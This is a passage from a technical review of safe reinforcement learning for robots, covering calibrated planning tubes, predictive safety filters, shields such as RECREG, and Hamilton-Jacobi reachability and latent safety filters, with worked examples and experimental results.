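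Nath and colleagues applied this method to a planner called SLS², which works in the compressed states of a world model. The planner calculates a *tube*, the set of states the robot could reach if every error took its worst value within the region. The whole tube must satisfy the safety constraint. If the tube extends 30 centimetres to each side of the planned path, for example, the path must stay at least 30 centimetres from any obstacle. SLS² also plans how the robot will correct its course, which lowers the growth factor and keeps the tube narrow.

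A separate network uses the compressed state to classify whether the robot is breaking the constraint. Nath and colleagues trained it on labelled images, then used conformal prediction again to limit how often it misses a violation.

They tested SLS² on three simulated tasks with about 35 attempts each. The table gives the share of attempts without a violation.

| Task and constraint | SLS² | Constraint but no tube | No constraint |
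|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-joint arm: avoid a range of joint angles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arm with a cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms with a rope: clear a bump | 100% | 69% | 54% |

The tube made a large difference in the cube and rope tasks. The robots completed the rope task slightly less often with the tube (89% of attempts) than without it (92%), and decisions took at most 9% longer. But a true violation rate of about 8% could still produce 35 attempts without a violation.

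The results also support the theorem less than they seem to. In the rope task, Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure probability to 40%, so the theorem guarantees at best a 60% chance that the robot stays inside its tube. The robot's perfect record in that task must be partly due to other causes, such as errors that were usually far from the worst case.

Exchangeability is the weakest assumption, because a planner chooses its own actions. If it selects plans that look good only because the model is wrong, the model's errors will be larger than those in the calibration data. SLS² therefore keeps the whole tube inside a region that covers about 90% of the calibration states. This limits how unfamiliar a state can be, but it doesn't stop the planner from selecting plans that rely on model errors within the region. Without the tube, the restriction had no consistent effect on safety.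 It raised the safety rate from 25% to 31% with the cube and lowered it from 78% to 69% with the rope.

In the main text, Nath and colleagues describe the calibration data as held out from training, but in an appendix they say it came from the same expert demonstrations they used to train the models. If any transitions were used for both training and calibration, the measured errors would be too small and the tubes too narrow.

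### Calibration on unfamiliar states

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) tested what happens when a robot has to leave the situations covered by its training data. Their planner gives more weight to errors measured near the planned state and action. Each calibration transition gets a weight of ρ to the power of its distance from that state and action, where ρ is at most 1.

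The weights also determine when the planner has too little relevant data. With 15 steps and a total failure probability of 10%, the weights must add up to at least 149 for the region to be finite. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 calibration transitions. If all of them are at a distance of 1, the weights add up to 500, which is enough. If they are all at a distance of 3, the weights add up to only 125, so the region is infinite and no plan through that state can pass.

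Even a finite region has a weaker guarantee here. The probability that it contains the true next state is at least 1 − δ minus a *coverage gap*, which depends on how much the errors at the new state differ from those in the calibration data. Srinivasan and colleagues can bound this gap if the distribution of errors changes gradually from place to place, but a patch of ice would break that assumption. The permitted failure probabilities also add up over successive decisions, so at 0.67% each, the guarantee reaches zero after 150 decisions even with no coverage gap.

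In the main test of calibration, a simulated car had to cross an area missing from its training data. The researchers had changed the steering there to pull the car towards an obstacle. The calibration premise failed as the car entered this unfamiliar area, and at first the true errors lay outside the predicted region. As the car added its own observations to the calibration data, the region grew to include the errors. This happened faster when the car started with fewer calibration transitions, because there was less old data to outweigh the new. The tubes were also wider in that case.

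In a related test, the car had to pass an obstacle in unfamiliar territory. The planner succeeded in all ten runs, while an ordinary planner without safety margins failed twice. A version that used a region of the same shape everywhere failed once.

A simulated quadcopter did less well. It had to fly around a sphere surrounded by an unfamiliar layer, only 20 centimetres thick, where a stronger downward force acted on the aircraft. The new planner succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four for the ordinary one. One of the new planner's two failures was a numerical problem that didn't lead to a collision. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the tube may need to expand faster. Learning from new errors works only if the agent has time to collect them before it reaches the hazard, and it has very little time in such a thin layer.

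### Too cautious to learn

An agent that plans for the worst case avoids situations it doesn't understand, but it can get the data to reduce its uncertainty only by entering them. In the bridge example, the robot could learn whether the bridge holds by crossing it once. If a 10% chance of collapse is above its limit, the robot never crosses, and its estimate stays at 10%.

This is probably why averaging worked better than the worst case in SMBPO. As and colleagues also warn that pessimism alone can leave an agent exploring too little. LAMBDA's optimism about reward helps only if some promising policy also meets the cost limit under pessimistic estimates. There may be no such policy at the start of training, when the models' predictions differ on almost everything.

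*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. The agent starts with a policy already known to be safe. It then looks for the policy that would teach it most about the environment, considering only those that meet the cost limit even under pessimistic predictions. The new data makes those predictions less pessimistic, so more policies become available. Under certain assumptions, ActSafe stays safe throughout learning with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite amount of experience. The model must be calibrated, and the environment must be regular enough for the agent to learn about nearby states from the ones it has visited. The version for camera images uses neural networks, with no proof that these assumptions hold.

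Srinivasan and colleagues tested a planner with the opposite incentive. It was penalized for moving away from its calibration data, so it took a longer route through familiar territory, where its predictions were more accurate. This is sensible when a robot has an immediate job to finish, but the robot learns nothing about the shorter route and will have to take the longer one again next time.

ActSafe depends on learning about dangerous actions from safe ones. A car can test how slippery a road is by braking gently at low speed, then predict what would happen at higher speeds. The robot can't test the bridge this way if the bridge shows no sign of weakness until it carries the robot's full weight. The robot must then get its information from another source, such as an engineer's inspection, or its designer must decide whether the crossing is worth a 10% risk.

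## Keeping a way back to safety at every step

Plans that contain no failure, including SafeDreamer's, can still end in an irrecoverable state. A designer can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state already known to be safe, such as a car being stopped. A *safety filter* applies this test to actions proposed by another source, such as a trained policy, a planner or a human driver.

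### How the filter decides

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) built the requirement into a planner called SafeMPC, which keeps a "return trajectory" to a safe region available at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, made it a separate component, the predictive safety filter, that works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Given a proposed action a^prop, the filter solves

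$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\;\lVert a_0-a^{\text{prop}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,a_i),\quad s_i\notin\text{failure},\quad s_H\in\mathcal S_{\text{safe}} .$$

Here f is the model, s₀ is the current state, H is the horizon and 𝒮_safe is the set of states known to be safe. If the proposed action begins a plan that avoids failure and ends in the safe set, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that begins such a plan.

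Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 21 metres from a pedestrian, and the policy proposes to coast for a tenth of a second. That would leave 19.5 metres, and the car needs 18.75 to stop, so the filter lets it coast. If the car were 20 metres away, coasting would leave only 18.5, so the filter would brake at about 1 metre per second squared instead. The car would then have just enough room to stop, and would have to brake at full force until it did. Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that the filter is only required to keep the system safe, and may perform poorly by other standards, such as comfort.

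### Why a safe continuation always remains

If the model is exact, a proof by induction shows that the agent never fails:

1. At the start, the agent has a plan of H steps that avoids failure and ends in the safe set.
2. The agent carries out the plan's first action. Because the model is exact, it arrives in the predicted state, which is not a failure state.
3. The other H − 1 actions still lead from there to the safe set, so the agent has a safe continuation.
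4. The filter looks for a new plan of H steps. If it finds one, the argument restarts from step 2.
5. If it finds none, the agent follows the rest of the last plan. If the filter keeps finding nothing, the agent reaches the safe set, where a controller supplied by the designer takes over.

The controller must prevent failure forever from any state in the safe set, but it may leave the set while doing so. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, with a safe set in which the pendulum hangs within 30 degrees of vertical and moves slowly. Their controller for this set applies no force. If the pendulum is moving outwards at 30 degrees, it will briefly leave the set without coming near the pendulum's safety limits. The agent therefore can't always extend an old plan by one step and still end in the set, which is why the proof needs plans that get shorter.

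The original argument for lookahead relied on two assumptions that are no longer needed. Unavoidable failure does not have to appear within the horizon, because every plan ends in a state from which the designer already knows how to avoid failure. The search does not have to find a new safe plan at every step, because the agent can still follow its previous one. A short horizon or a weak search therefore reduces reward rather than safety. With a 15-step horizon, for instance, the filter would keep the car below about 8.4 metres per second, the most speed it can lose in 14 steps of full braking.

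The other assumptions are still needed. The designer must label the failure states, the model must be accurate along the plan, and the agent must start with a safe plan. The states in the safe set must also actually be safe. A stopped car may not qualify, because it won't hit a pedestrian but another vehicle can still hit it.

### Leaving room for model error

With an inexact model, the agent may not arrive in the predicted state, and the rest of the old plan may no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger's remedy is to tighten the limits on states and actions by a margin that grows along the plan. The margin at step i is

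$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{\,i/2}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where ε is the margin at the first step and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is smaller when feedback can correct deviations faster. After each step, every remaining action in the old plan moves one place forward and faces a slightly looser limit. The difference leaves room for the latest error.

The pendulum had to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees on one side or −60 degrees on the other. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, a backup plan must stay below 181 degrees after one step and below 149 degrees after ten. The margin would reach 100% at step 58, so no plan longer than that could pass. The filter also rejects plans that go through states where the model's predictions are too uncertain.

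Learning started with little data, all from near the pendulum's hanging position. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, the pendulum had swung upright without breaking a limit. The same learning policy broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less as the model improved. This is encouraging, but a pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and speed.

The theorem guarantees that, for any margin, a small enough model error keeps the system safe with the chosen probability, but it doesn't specify how small. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest reducing the permitted error until every simulated run stays within the limits. They also used simulation to choose the pendulum's margins. These simulations draw their dynamics from the agent's estimate of the environment, so they can't reveal an error that the estimate excludes.

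In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) instead calculate confidence intervals around whole predicted trajectories, which again hold only if the statistical model is reliable. They tested their planner on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart.

Even small departures from the assumptions can leave a filter without a valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery mechanism that solves a second planning problem, which penalizes violations of the system's limits instead of forbidding them and therefore always has a solution. The resulting plans steer the system back towards states where the ordinary filter works. This reduces the damage from a broken assumption, but the system may already have exceeded its limits by the time recovery starts.

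### Backup policies, shields and human judgement

A filter can save computation by checking one continuation instead of searching for the best. In *model predictive shielding*, developed by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, the designer supplies a backup policy. The shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allows the action if the simulation reaches the safe set. If the backup policy only brakes, the shield rejects actions after which the car could reach safety only by swerving. A 2024 extension, dynamic model predictive shielding, uses a short search to choose the replacement action, so the agent can make progress on its task while it recovers.

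Other shields start from a rule written in formal logic. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the classical approach, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer writes the rule and a simplified description of how the environment can behave. Before the agent acts, an algorithm uses both to compute a monitor that overrides any action that could lead to a violation. The description has to be pessimistic, so the method suits known environments or simple rules. *Probabilistic shields* are less pessimistic because they calculate the probability of a violation, but they need the probability of every transition.

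A formal rule can cover more than a set of failure states. In the video game *Seaquest*, for example, a rule may require a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An image of the submarine doesn't show whether it has broken this rule, so the shield must also count the steps since the pickup.

If no model is available, the agent can learn one. Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), runs rollouts in the latent states of a Dreamer model and hands control to a backup policy if the estimated risk is too high. Recovery RL, one of the methods compared with SMBPO, switches to its learned recovery policy when a critic's risk estimate exceeds a threshold. That estimate assumes that the task policy and the recovery policy will continue to share control. An action may therefore get a high risk estimate because of what the task policy would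 do later, even if the recovery policy could avoid all harm. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this causes unnecessary interventions.

A designer may also recognise danger without being able to define it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained four networks to imitate a person's judgement of which states are catastrophic. Before each action, their agent, MBHI, runs its policy forward in a learned model. If the networks predict a catastrophe, a planner chooses a different action.

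MBHI looks ahead, while HIRL imitates human judgement without doing so. In one task used to compare them, a puck had to avoid a forbidden area. Both methods worked when the puck could stop within a single step. When it needed 13 steps to stop from full speed, HIRL failed, while MBHI had almost no catastrophes. MBHI also used an exploration bonus and different penalties, so lookahead may not explain the whole difference. Once MBHI's rollouts were long enough, extending them brought little further benefit.

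The human labelling took three hours for the simpler tasks and five hours for a four-legged robot. At a tenth of a second per label, three hours is about 108,000 labels. To collect enough examples of danger, Xu and colleagues started some episodes near the obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. MBHI also doesn't require its rollouts to end in a safe state, so it has no guarantee like that of the predictive safety filter.

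These methods demand different things of the designer:

| Method | How it checks a proposed action | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | Searches for a plan that ends in the safe set | Failure states, a model with an error bound, a safe set and its controller |
| Model predictive shielding | Simulates a backup policy after the action | A model, failure states, a safe set and a backup policy |
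| Classical shield | Consults a monitor computed in advance | A formal rule and a cautious description of the environment |
| Probabilistic shield | Calculates the probability of a violation | A formal rule and all transition probabilities |
| AMBS | Runs rollouts in a learned world model | A way to label violations and a risk threshold |
| Recovery RL | Consults a learned critic | A way to label failures and a risk threshold |
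| MBHI | Runs the policy forward and imitates human judgement | Hours of human labels and a rollout length |

The methods that need least from the designer have to learn the rest from experience, which usually includes failures.

### RECREG

RECREG tests how much safety depends on knowing the environment by running the same shield with an exact model, a learned model or no model. It trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. The backup policy's objective does not discount before a violation, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. This avoids the very large penalties that SMBPO's formula requires for delayed violations.

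At step t, the shield allows the task policy's action only if taking it and then following the backup policy forever would carry a risk below a limit ε_t. By the theorem, the total risk stays within ε if the step limits add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk from the start is also below ε. For example, if ε is 5% and an episode lasts 400 steps, dividing ε evenly gives each step a limit of 0.0125%.

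The proof does not cover the case where the shield rejects the task policy's first action and the backup policy's own first action carries a risk of, say, 4.9%. If the agent survives, the later step limits still allow almost another 5%, so the total risk can approach 10%. The theorem becomes correct if the initial risk and the step limits add up to at most ε.

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested RECREG on small problems where the agent could store a value for every state. The table compares RECREG's three versions with ProbShield, a probabilistic shield from 2025, and with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores safety. Each cell gives the average return and the share of episodes without a violation.

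| Task (safety target) | Exact model | ProbShield | Learned model | No model | Q-learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Media streaming (96%) | −21.4 / 95.1% | −26.0 / 99.0% | −22.9 / 98.5% | −21.7 / 96.1% | 0.0 / 0% |
| Bridge crossing (95%) | 1.00 / 100% | 0.93 / 97.8% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 0.30 / 36.8% |
| Coloured grid (99%) | 26.3 / 99.7% | 19.0 / 98.5% | 23.2 / 99.6% | 26.5 / 97.9% | 32.7 / 0% |
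| Mini Pacman (99%) | 1.00 / 99.7% | 0.97 / 99.3% | 0.06 / 98.4% | 0.91 / 89.4% | 0.99 / 39.6% |

In Mini Pacman, the version with an exact model earned full reward and met its safety target. The version with a learned model earned almost nothing, and the one without a model broke the rule in about one episode in ten. Each of these two versions fell below its safety target in four of the nine small tests, although some shortfalls were within the margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli say most deviations came in larger state spaces, where estimation and exploration are harder.

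For camera images, RECREG uses a Dreamer model and runs 512 rollouts before each action. It switches to the backup policy if more than about five rollouts contain a violation. In *Seaquest*, RECREG broke the rule about surfacing within 30 steps 2.5 times per 10,000 steps and AMBS broke it 2.0 times, compared with 17.9 for DreamerV3 without a shield. Neither shield reduced the score. Under another rule, which largely coincided with playing well, unshielded DreamerV3 was nearly as safe as the shielded agents.

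The shields reduced reward more in Safety Gym. In the harder of two tasks with the Point robot, RECREG cut the share of unsafe steps from 18.8% to 2.1%, but return fell from 20.6 to 7.9. AMBS performed about as well as RECREG there. Training took roughly twice as long with either shield as without one.

RECREG's theorem doesn't cover these larger tests because it requires the per-step limits to add up to less than 1 over an episode. The tests used a limit of 1% per step, and a *Seaquest* episode can last 27,000 steps, so the limits can add up to 270.

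### Who supplies the safe set?

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in danger, so stopping is not always a way to stay safe. Critics can fairly object that a filter solves the problem only where someone has already found a safe set.

However, the known safe set can be small. In the pendulum example, it covered only gentle swings near the bottom, yet the filter let the pendulum swing all the way up because backup plans could bring it down again. An agent can also enlarge the set as it learns. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) estimates the set from data from past episodes, and *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) lets the designer choose how cautious a probabilistic safe set should be. RECREG's backup policy only has to be good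 enough from the starting states, and the shield allows more actions as that policy improves. All these methods still need a safe place to start, and a set estimated from data is safe only with some probability.

### Filters and exploration

Like worst-case planning, a filter can leave the agent too cautious to learn. This need not be permanent, since the pendulum's filter intervened less as data accumulated. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), the agent starts to explore when its filter can't find a safe action, aiming to find one before it leaves the safe set. The paper proves that this is safe with high probability if the agent takes measurements often enough.

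With a learned model, RECREG's guarantee holds only if the agent has tried every action in every state a minimum number of times, including the actions that the shield is meant to block. For the bridge-crossing task, with 400 states, a four-step lookahead and an evenly divided budget, that minimum is more than 400 billion trials of each action in each state. The shield worked well in that task with far less data, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

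### Policies that depend on their filter

A policy trained behind a perfect filter never experiences the harm its actions would cause. In one version of the puck task, Xu and colleagues gave the agent no penalty when the filter blocked an action. They calculated that a policy with no knowledge of the forbidden area would cross it in about a quarter of episodes. The trained policy did somewhat better, because the filter sometimes mistakenly let the agent experience a catastrophe, but it never became reliably safe.

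Learning from blocked actions is part of the solution. MBHI penalises the agent for approaching states that its networks classify as dangerous. Strong penalties close to the obstacle reduced catastrophes, but extending them over a wider area slowed learning without making the agent safer. RECREG assigns every rejected action a value of zero, which works only if rewards are never negative. In the media-streaming task, where one action loses the agent a point, rejected actions would have higher values than safe ones unless the designer first shifted the rewards.

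The designer can also leave the filter on permanently. The proofs hold for any task policy, so depending on the filter is harmless as long as the proofs' assumptions hold. But a policy can learn to exploit a filter's errors, just as it can exploit a model's. A filter with a valid worst-case error bound can withstand this, whereas one whose learned model is only accurate on average may become less safe as the policy improves.

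## Learning which states are still safe

A safety filter that searches or simulates before every action repeats similar work thousands of times. An agent can instead do this work in advance and store the result as a function that gives, for each state, the largest safety margin the agent can maintain from then on. Control theorists call this approach *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. In principle it finds every safe state, so the designer doesn't have to supply a smaller safe set.

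### The smallest margin ahead

The designer first chooses a *margin function* ℓ(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failure states. For the car, it can be the gap to the pedestrian. The *reachability value* is the smallest margin the agent will ever meet if it acts as safely as possible:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t).$$

A negative value means that the state is a failure or irrecoverable, and a positive one means that it is safe. The value satisfies a Bellman equation, which links each state to the next:

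$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here f is the model. The smallest margin from now on is the smaller of two values: the present margin and the smallest margin that follows the best action. An ordinary critic adds up future costs, while this one keeps only the smallest margin.

For the braking car, the equation has an exact solution. At speed v and full braking a, the car travels v²/2a before it stops, and no other action leaves a larger gap. From a distance x, the value is therefore

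$$V(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

and the car is safe exactly when x > v²/2a. At 15 metres per second and a distance of 19 metres, the value is 0.25 metres. One step of full braking leaves it unchanged, because the value already counts the distance the car covers while braking. One step of coasting lowers it to −1.25. An agent that knows V can reject coasting after predicting a single step.

A planner that looks T seconds ahead detects an unavoidable collision only if it would occur within that time under full braking. When T is shorter than the stopping time, this requires a distance x ≤ vT − aT²/2. The planner therefore misses a range of positions, (v − aT)²/2a metres wide, from which a collision is already unavoidable. The table gives the largest distance at which the planner can detect an unavoidable collision, assuming a perfect model and search.

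| Lookahead | At 15 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 steps | 6.75 m | 14.25 m |
| 10 steps | 12 m | 27 m |
| 25 steps | 18.75 m | 56.25 m |
| Reachability value | 18.75 m | 75 m |

If the obstacle can move, like a lorry, the designer may want a value that holds whatever its driver does. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard robust version, a game in which an opponent picks the worst disturbance.

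### Making the value learnable

Traditional methods calculate V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Reinforcement learning can approximate V without a grid, but the Bellman equation above is a poor target for learning because it has more than one solution.

Suppose a car is parked for good 10 metres from a wall, so its value should be 10. If the critic's first estimate is 3, the update gives min{10, 3} = 3, and the error never shrinks. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this problem with a discount factor:

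$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the parked car rises from 3 to 3.7, then to 4.33, and eventually to 10. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. It notes that the discounted equation has a single solution, which approaches the original value as γ approaches 1.

When the discount factor γ is below 1, however, discounting can make a doomed state look safe. Suppose the margin stays at 10 until the agent fails and is −1 from then on. The discounted value n steps before the failure is 10 − 11γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is already positive at n = 10. With γ = 0.9999, it stays negative up to about n = 950. Discounting therefore brings back a kind of horizon, though it can be very long. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*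 (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing what the value means, and proposes one that leaves the boundary of the safe set unchanged.

### Cost critics and control barrier functions

A critic that estimates expected cost can rate a small chance of disaster as better than many minor costs. Suppose a car is certain to scrape the kerb twice on one route, at a cost of 1 each time, and has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian on another, at a cost of 100. The expected costs are 2 and 1, so the critic rates the second route as better. A worst-case reachability value rules out the second route, and allows the first if the designer doesn't count a scrape as a failure. The reachability value is less suitable for harms that are acceptable in moderation, because a single step in a failure state makes it negative.

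A *control barrier function* B limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. It must be positive only in states outside the failure set, and every state must offer an action that satisfies

$$B\big(f(s,a)\big)\ge\alpha B(s),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1 .$$

A filter based on B replaces a proposed action with the closest one that meets this condition. The gap to the pedestrian wouldn't work as a barrier function. At 15 metres per second and a gap of 10 metres, the gap shrinks by about 1.5 metres in one step even under full braking, so with α = 0.9 no action meets the condition.

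The reachability value does work, at least inside the safe set, because its Bellman equation implies that the best action never lowers it. Suppose the car is 28.75 metres away, so V is 10. With α = 0.9, the filter requires the next value to be at least 9. Coasting would reduce V to 8.5, so the filter brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. A filter that only switches between the task policy and a safety policy would let the car coast until V was almost zero, then brake at full force.

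### Reachability in earlier safe reinforcement learning

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, a model-free approach from 2022, replaced the limit on expected cost with a limit on the reachability value. The agent maximises reward while keeping that value within the safe range wherever it can. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) trained their agent, DRPO, partly on predicted data to reduce violations during learning.

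A learned model's predictions are uncertain, so DRPO learns a bell-shaped distribution for the value of each action and requires a pessimistic quantile of it to be safe. If the predicted margin averages 2 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, its 5% quantile is about 0.4 metres, and the action counts as safe. But if the standard deviation is 2 metres, the quantile falls to about −1.3 metres, and the action counts as unsafe.

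DRPO also trains a shield policy that considers only safety and takes over during training whenever the main policy's action fails the test. After training, the agent makes a less abrupt correction by searching for an acceptable action between the two policies' choices. Yu and colleagues report that DRPO achieves returns similar to those of other methods in tracking and navigation tasks, with far fewer violations during training.

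Iterative reachability estimation, introduced in 2023, also trains the agent to return to the safe set when it is outside it, with as little violation as possible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that learned values take many samples to estimate, which makes it hard to guarantee safety when the agent has few attempts.

### Latent safety filters

Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to describe with equations. If a robot arm picks up an open bag of Skittles by its closed end, the sweets will fall out. No simple formula gives the distance to a spill, and simulating a soft bag full of sweets is difficult. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such hazards that works in the latent states of a world model:

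1. Record the robot's camera images and movements. For the Skittles task, the researchers used 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills.
2. Train a world model to predict the next latent state.
3. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier on the latent states. Its output serves as the margin function.
4. Train a critic for the reachability value and a safety policy that maximises it, using only rollouts in the world model.
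5. In use, predict one step ahead with the proposed action. If the value of the predicted state is above a small threshold, allow the action. Otherwise, let the safety policy act.

In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, after the neighbouring blocks had fallen. The reachability value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

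Without a filter, the task policy toppled a block in 36% of 50 trials. With the latent filter, this fell to 20%, and the arm lifted its block in all the other trials. Nakamura and colleagues also tried the type of risk critic used in SQRL, trained in the same world model. With a risk limit of 10%, the arm toppled a block in 28% of trials. With a limit of 5%, it toppled one in 22% and never lifted the block in another 70%. The difference between 20% and 22% is one trial, so the main advantage of the reachability value was that the arm could still lift its block. The reachability value still needed a hand-picked threshold of 0.4, although in theory the threshold should be zero.

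For the test on a real Franka arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy. They recorded demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while its opening was sealed, then tested the policy with the bag open. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. With so few trials, the policy's true failure rate with the filter could be anywhere between about 8% and 55%. A good task policy spilled one Skittle in 15 lifts with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

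The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours but failed with two kinds of M&M's. The M&M's bags are stiffer, and the model had never learned how they move.

The latent version also protects less against rare disasters, because its Bellman equation averages over the next states the model predicts. If an action leads to a value of 1 with 99% probability and −10 otherwise, the average is 0.89, so the action looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that CVaR or the worst of several samples could replace the average.

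### When the model imagines an escape

A world model with no data on a hazard may predict that the hazard is harmless. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into a forbidden region that is missing from the training data. In the model's rollout, the car reappears somewhere safe.

Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It measures epistemic uncertainty u by the disagreement in an ensemble of networks and changes the margin function to

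$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where z is the latent state, ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ sets the scale. If ℓ is 2, κ and ε are 1 and u is 1.5, the new margin is −0.5. Because the critic trains on this margin, the filter also avoids familiar states from which the robot could not help entering unfamiliar ones.

The ensemble evaluates the latent state together with the action that follows it. Checking the predicted state alone works badly, because a made-up prediction often looks like an ordinary state. In a test where the model's training data contained no failures, a filter that checked only predicted states classed 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

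Seo and colleagues set ε using conformal prediction on held-out recordings. In their Jenga experiment, this guarantees that at least 90% of the steps will pass in at least 90% of familiar trajectories. The guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't establish how often the filter will detect an unfamiliar step.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results of 1,000 trials per filter. "LatentSafe" is the filter that doesn't account for uncertainty, and the filter in the last row uses a measure that doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness.

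| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had the most safe successes, although the version in the last row failed slightly less often. It also replaced five times as many actions as LatentSafe did.

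Seo and colleagues used a real arm playing Jenga to replay 50 sequences of movements that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe. The replays didn't test whether the robot could still finish its task. They also propose that the robot should stop and ask for help if even the safety policy's action has an uncertain outcome, which is more suitable for an arm playing Jenga than for a moving vehicle.

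### Interfering less

Switching abruptly to the safety policy can prevent a spill, but it can also keep the robot from ever lifting the bag. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tried to use the learned value as a barrier function instead, and found two obstacles. A classifier gives almost the same output for every safe state, so the value barely changes until the last moment and can't be used to tell which actions are safer. The critic also learns mainly from the safety policy's cautious actions, so its estimates are poor for the actions a task policy proposes.

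LatentCBF penalises sharp changes in the classifier's output and trains the critic on actions from both policies. On a real robot arm, it raised the rate of safe task completion from 38% to 80%. The supporting theorem shows that a smooth margin function is enough to make the value smooth. But the theorem applies only if γL < 1, where γ is the discount factor and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. With γ = 0.9999, that excludes any environment where differences can grow by more than about 0.01% per step.

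Each of these filters enforces one fixed constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user set the constraint at run time, by defining failure as similarity to a chosen latent state. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes its constraint in words. In a block-stacking task, it usually guided the arm to the right block, but the arm completed the whole stack much less often. *CrossSafe* (2026) works towards a single filter for robots with different bodies.

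### Errors near the boundary

An exact reachability value proves which states are safe, but a learned one doesn't, because the world model, the classifier and the critic can all be wrong. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that their filter therefore has no formal assurance. Nath and colleagues say that latent safety certificates often rely on heuristic approximations. Their own planner, SLS², puts calibrated limits on its errors.

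Errors in the learned value matter most near the boundary of the safe set. An error of half a metre makes no difference if the true value is 30 metres, but it can reverse the decision if the true value is 0.3 metres. Data is often scarce near the boundary too, because careful demonstrators stay away from it. A filter that intervenes as late as possible also lets the task policy go right up to the boundary.

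Seo and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert trajectories, which never entered an unsafe state, and 50 random ones. LatentSafe classed 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Across all starting states from which the car could avoid the obstacle, both safety policies succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. But from 181 difficult states in which the car was heading for the obstacle, LatentSafe's policy succeeded 63% of the time and UNISafe's 82%. With 500 random trajectories in the data, the two filters' values were equally accurate, so more data near the boundary had the same benefit as modelling the uncertainty.

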